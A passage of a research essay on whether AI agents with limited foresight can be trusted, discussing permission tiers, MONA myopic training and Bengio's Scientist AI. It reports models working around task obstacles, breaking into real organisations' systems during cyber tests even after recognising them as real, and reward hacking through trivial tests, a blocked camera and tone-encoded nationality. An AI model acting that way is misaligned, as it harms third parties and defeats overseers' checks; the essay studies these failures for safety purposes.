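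Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. According to Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, the company partly blames training. If training rewards a workaround by mistake, the model may learn the method and use it elsewhere. Many of the tasks were also unclear or impossible, much like those in BLIND-ACT. In response, Anthropic is repairing or removing the training environments that encourage workarounds, and it has cut off live internet access in its internal tests. The next section examines this kind of restriction.

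### Seeing that the target is real

An earlier set of incidents shows more clearly what models foresaw. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described tests in which models had to break into a fictional company's network. The models were told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real.

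Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that if it was on the real internet, its planned action would be a real attack and would not be okay. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and never reconsidered, even when real computers began to respond. The third model, a newer one for internal research, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

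Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. It correctly predicted what would happen under a certain condition, but it was wrong about whether that condition held. This could count as a failure of foresight, but Mythos 5 had a strong incentive to reach the convenient answer, because the other answer meant giving up on the task. A person who reasoned this way about a loaded gun would get little sympathy. The company had also misled it. The people who set the task believed they had made it safe, like the man in *Dixon v Bell* who thought the gun was harmless without its priming.

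Such incidents may be very rare or fairly common, depending on the conditions. Anthropic found these three in six of 141,006 test runs. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as severe. However, when the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took actions beyond the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers.

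It can be hard to tell what an agent foresaw, even with full transcripts. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the Institute was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

### Why it matters which way an agent fails

To avoid a harm, an agent has to be able to foresee it, actually consider it, and then hold back. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent could foresee a certain kind of harm in 90% of cases, considers it in half of those, and holds back in 80% of the cases where it considers it. It then avoids the harm 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). Perfect foresight would raise this only to 40%, whereas considering the harm whenever it could foresee it would raise it to 72%.

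If the agent holds back only 10% of the time when it foresees a harm, it avoids 4.5% of harms. Making it consider every harm it can foresee would raise this to only 9%, and a better world model would raise it by even less. If training has taught the agent to get round obstacles, better forecasts might also help it do so.

Only the first kind of failure fits premise 4, that some agents cannot anticipate the relevant effects. This failure is a lack of competence, and a truster can deal with it by entrusting less to the agent or by supplying the missing forecast. An agent that could have foreseen the harm but didn't consider it needs a reminder, or someone to check its work. When an agent foresees the harm and goes ahead, the fault lies in how it responds to the people who depend on it, whether or not a machine can be responsive in Jones's sense. An agent that creates the impossible partition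 because the user asked for it has followed the user's words with little regard for the user's interests. A nephew who notices the wet carpet and keeps watering the plants on his list does much the same.

The evidence suggests that agents fail in all three ways, and that they often foresaw the effects of their actions or could have. A general reminder had a large effect, agents left simulators unused, and written warnings changed nothing. LeCun may still be right about kitchens, and about effects that no transcript mentions because the agent never thought of them.

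Before she leaves, the aunt can test for some of this by asking the agent what would happen to the neighbours if it closed the main valve. If it doesn't know, she shouldn't let it control the valve. A good answer shows only that it can foresee the effect when asked, so she would also want to see what it does in a staged leak, when nobody mentions the neighbours and closing the main valve is the quickest way to finish the job.

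## Limiting what an AI agent may do, or how far ahead it plans

If the aunt disconnects the main valve from the agent, she no longer has to worry about whether it would think of the neighbours. An agent with poor foresight might therefore warrant trust if someone limits it enough that the effects it misses no longer matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to limit an AI agent. Developers can confine its knowledge to one field, reduce the range of its actions, let it plan only over a short horizon, or have a more trustworthy AI check its proposed actions.

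### Permissions and confirmation

The most familiar way to limit an agent is to restrict its actions. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) defines that boundary as the terms on which people hand decisions to an agent, including what it may do, with how much authority, under whose oversight, and when control returns to a person. The paper sorts actions into three tiers: those the agent may carry out without review, those it may propose but not carry out until a person approves them, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions.

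Arora and colleagues' main example is a hospital agent that prepares patients for discharge. It may read charts, compare lists of medicines, and draft discharge instructions, which a clinician must approve. It may not sign the discharge order or change a patient's standing medication. If information is still missing from a chart after two hours, the agent must stop. They developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested it on working systems.

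The aunt could let her agent read the sensors and run the feeder, make it ask before it books a plumber, and keep it away from the main valve. If the agent understands feeders well enough, it can foresee the effects that matter in the tasks it may still do without asking. Premise 4 of the argument against trusting agents with limited foresight is that some agents cannot anticipate the relevant effects. That premise is then false of this agent in this smaller task.

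But a pipe may burst while the aunt is asleep, and the main valve may be the only one that would stop the water. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) suggests a compromise for a similar problem in computer security. A cyber-defence agent may act quickly to contain an attack temporarily, but needs an operator's confirmation before it changes any policy permanently. The house agent could likewise close the main valve for 20 minutes while it rings the aunt and the building's caretaker. An agent has less need to predict the harm from an action that people can easily undo, so long as somebody notices the harm in time.

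Harmless permissions can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read someone's calendar and post on their public page could announce that their house will be empty until Monday. Arora and colleagues want the rules to require a check before any action that changes something and to forbid dangerous combinations of tools, though somebody still has to identify those combinations.

### When to ask, and when to stop asking

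*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) replaces fixed tiers with a "delegation envelope". The agent acts inside the envelope and asks at its edge. It refers anything outside the envelope to someone else or does nothing. The more serious an action is, the more confident the agent must be that it has authority to take it.

A simple calculation shows why the threshold should rise. Suppose a mistake would cost *L*, asking the aunt costs *k* in inconvenience, and asking always prevents the mistake. An agent that is right with probability *p* should act without asking only if

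(1 − p)L < k, that is, if p > 1 − k/L.

If asking costs $2, the agent should be 90% sure before it risks $20 of plants, and 99.95% sure before it risks $4,000 of water damage.

To apply this rule, the agent needs to know how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that doesn't consider the neighbours will treat closing the main valve as a minor step and won't ask. Fixed tiers avoid this problem for dangers the designers foresaw, but they also make the agent ask about many harmless things.

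The aunt could relax the limits as the agent's record grows, as graduated licences do for drivers. An agent that errs in 1% of its decisions has about a 5% chance of making 300 without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean run that long is fairly good evidence that it errs less often than that. But the run is evidence only about similar decisions, and a few hundred uneventful feedings are little evidence of how the agent would handle a burst pipe. The company may also replace the model overnight, so Arora and colleagues want developers to retest the boundaries between tiers after every upgrade.

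*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends something like aviation's graded certification for AI agents in power grids, vehicles and other critical systems. Aviation regulators demand far more evidence for software that could crash an aircraft than for software that runs the cabin entertainment. Under such a scheme, the house agent would need much better evidence for the valve than for the feeder.

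Asking for confirmation protects the aunt only if she understands the question. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) observes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences those people cannot realistically assess in the time available. Adding an explanation may not help, because Lumbroso cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

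Lumbroso proposes that an agent should record, with each important choice, what would have led it to choose differently. For example, someone can check the explanation "I closed the valve under the sink because the pipe above the valve was dry", but not "I took appropriate action to stop the leak". Lumbroso supports the proposal mostly with episodes from his own work, which he offers as illustrations rather than as evidence that it improves results.

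### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how developers train an agent without changing its permissions. Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Sometimes an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, because the early steps may look innocent.

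MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, makes this judgment without seeing the outcome. Later rewards no longer count towards an earlier action, so the agent has no incentive to set them up.

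Suppose a company trains agents to look after houses, partly on moisture readings, and an agent could move the sensor to a dry shelf. The overseer finds this odd and takes off 1 point, but the dry readings later earn the agent 5. Ordinary training adds these to get 4, which makes the agent more likely to repeat the move, while MONA counts only the −1. The overseer doesn't have to work out what the agent would gain by moving the sensor, as long as some other step looks better to them.

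In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then write programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

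Another experiment used a small grid on which an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, but an agent that obstructed the camera could push in both blocks and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the team's published results for a neural network. After ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. However, the overseer had perfect foresight, because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already behaved correctly.

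Heath also tried overseers that had to learn what to approve. With the best one, the agent didn't cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may reflect too little training. The absence of cheating isn't very reassuring either, since an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat.

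Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too low in stakes to justify losing such strategies. Agents now do much longer and riskier work, so that advice may no longer hold.

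### The overseer's foresight

MONA removes the agent's reward for using predictions to set up later gains, but it doesn't make the agent less able to predict the future. The overseer has to judge which steps will turn out well, so an overseer who doesn't know that the neighbours share the water supply will approve of closing the main valve, and the agent will learn to close it.

Letting the overseer see the results can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them. In one version, a fixed copy of the model decided on each rewritten application, and they scored the rewrite by whether that decision earned a reward. The model in training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, because the fixed copy picked up the hints.

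An overseer who only imagines the results can also be fooled. In an interview with the MONA researcher David Lindner, Filan (2025) raised an objection he credits to Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. If the overseer pictures a bestseller and doesn't notice that it would be propaganda, myopic training will reward the first step towards propaganda. Lindner had already granted that an agent can have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step. But he expects that steps preparing for a later trick will usually look strange to people. That seems plausible for moving a sensor, but less so for writing a persuasive first paragraph.

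Looking further ahead makes a trustee more dependable only when serving the truster is the best way to get future gains. In Hardin's account of trust, the nephew behaves well because he can see future gains, which depend on satisfying his aunt, who would find out if he held a party. The agent's gains depended instead on a sensor it could move, so the results need not conflict with Hardin's account.

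### Predicting without pursuing goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to separate prediction from action altogether. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the system that his non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build. They say that agency depends on intelligence, the range of available actions, and goals. They want to keep the intelligence but limit the actions and goals.

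The system's core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, for example "closing this valve will leave the neighbours without water". It could check an ordinary agent's proposals and block those with too high a risk of harm. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued that this checking requires a good predictor, and that a predictor doesn't need goals.

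Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set two main conditions for training such a predictor. One is that the training data must record what a source said without treating it as true. If a website says a valve is safe to close, the data records that the website said so, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say, along with their goals and deceptions.

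The other condition is that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it. Suppose the aunt reads a prediction that no plumber will come on Sunday, so she doesn't ring one. No plumber comes, and the prediction is right. If training rewarded such successes, the predictor could learn to make its predictions come true. It may still predict the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for causing them.

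Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. To use invented figures, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

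The proof concerns hidden goals and does not cover honest mistakes. If the predictor has no information about the building's pipes, it may wrongly predict that closing the main valve is harmless, even without a hidden goal.

### Doubts about Scientist AI

Critics have questioned whether the separation would last. According to *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, someone who asked the system how to cure cancer might get a list of steps that included building an AI agent to do it. The safety check could block that answer, but only if it detected the danger. The critic also argues that good science requires actively looking for information. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system wouldn't do this. If two theories fit the data equally well, it would average over them without seeking a new experiment.

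A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, which shares its title with the 2025 paper, argues that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that this could lead to something equivalent to lasting goals. In response to similar worries, Bengio and colleagues say that predicting one's own effects is different from being trained to bring them about. They also require the system to state its reasoning in language, which should make goals harder to hide. But they admit that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so this concern isn't fully answered.

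People can also turn the predictor into an agent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that people can ask it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely, then take the best one. He considers this an advantage because people want agents. He thinks similar guarantees could cover these agents, but the 2026 proof does not. Wiblin also reports doubts about whether the system would arrive in time to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million, and a full-scale model would cost billions.

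### Foreseeing harm and planning for one's own ends

These researchers try to limit how far ahead agents plan, but others think agents need more foresight to be safe. LeCun warned about agents that can't predict the effects of their actions. In the BLIND-ACT tests, agents pursued tasks despite obvious problems. Al-Refai and colleagues think a trustworthy agent has to foresee disturbances such as faults and attacks, cope with them, and stay within safe limits.

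The two sides are mostly worried about different failures. LeCun worries about an agent that closes the main valve without realising that the neighbours will lose their water, while Farquhar and colleagues worry about one that moves the sensor to earn more reward later. An agent can fail in either way without failing in the other. The one that closes the valve may have no plan beyond stopping the leak, and the one that moves the sensor may know exactly what the undetected water will do to the floor. Better predictions of harm could help the first agent but would not remove the second one's incentive to move the sensor.

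Premise 3 of the argument against trusting agents with limited foresight requires a trustee to anticipate the relevant effects of its actions, but not to plan for its own later gain, except on an account like Hardin's. So on most accounts, developers can limit that kind of planning without making an agent less trustworthy. Bengio suggests combining short planning horizons for agents with a predictor that checks them and understands as much as possible.

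But developers can't simply remove one kind of foresight and leave the other, because an agent that understands where water flows can use that knowledge to protect the floor or to find a dry place for the sensor. MONA and Scientist AI therefore try to control what an AI does with its predictions. Both approaches may also hinder long plans that serve the user. If the aunt wants an agent to spend a year reducing her heating bills, the agent's best first step may make sense only to someone who can see the whole plan.

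### Who is trusted when an agent has limits

Each of these limits requires somebody else to foresee what the agent may miss. Whoever sets the permissions must know which actions are dangerous, MONA's overseer must judge where each step leads, and those who run a Scientist AI must decide which harms it checks for and how much risk is too much. The aunt therefore has to trust these people too, and she may find it hard to tell whether she should. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 30 AI agents in which 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluation and 23 had no outside testing. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, but a customer can't rely on unpublished results.

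The limits also have to be actually enforced. Anthropic's July incidents could happen only because the models had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Cutting off live access, as the company has since done in its internal tests, should prevent such harm if the cut is complete.

How much the aunt must trust the agent itself depends on what the limits still allow it to do. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same piece of code. A developer who reads the code before accepting it can catch a mistake. If an agent adds the code to a product without review, a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the product fails, so the severity of a possible failure matters much more. When one agent builds on another's work, the developer also depends on agents whose work nobody has reviewed. *Accountable partial understanding*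 therefore requires every chain of delegation to lead back to a human in a form people can follow.

A valve with no motor stays open whatever the agent does, so the aunt only has to rely on the plumbing. If the valve has a motor and the agent is only told not to use it, she also has to trust the agent to obey. Some Claude models in Anthropic's reports worked around restrictions that stopped them from finishing a task, so she would do better to leave the motor off the main valve.
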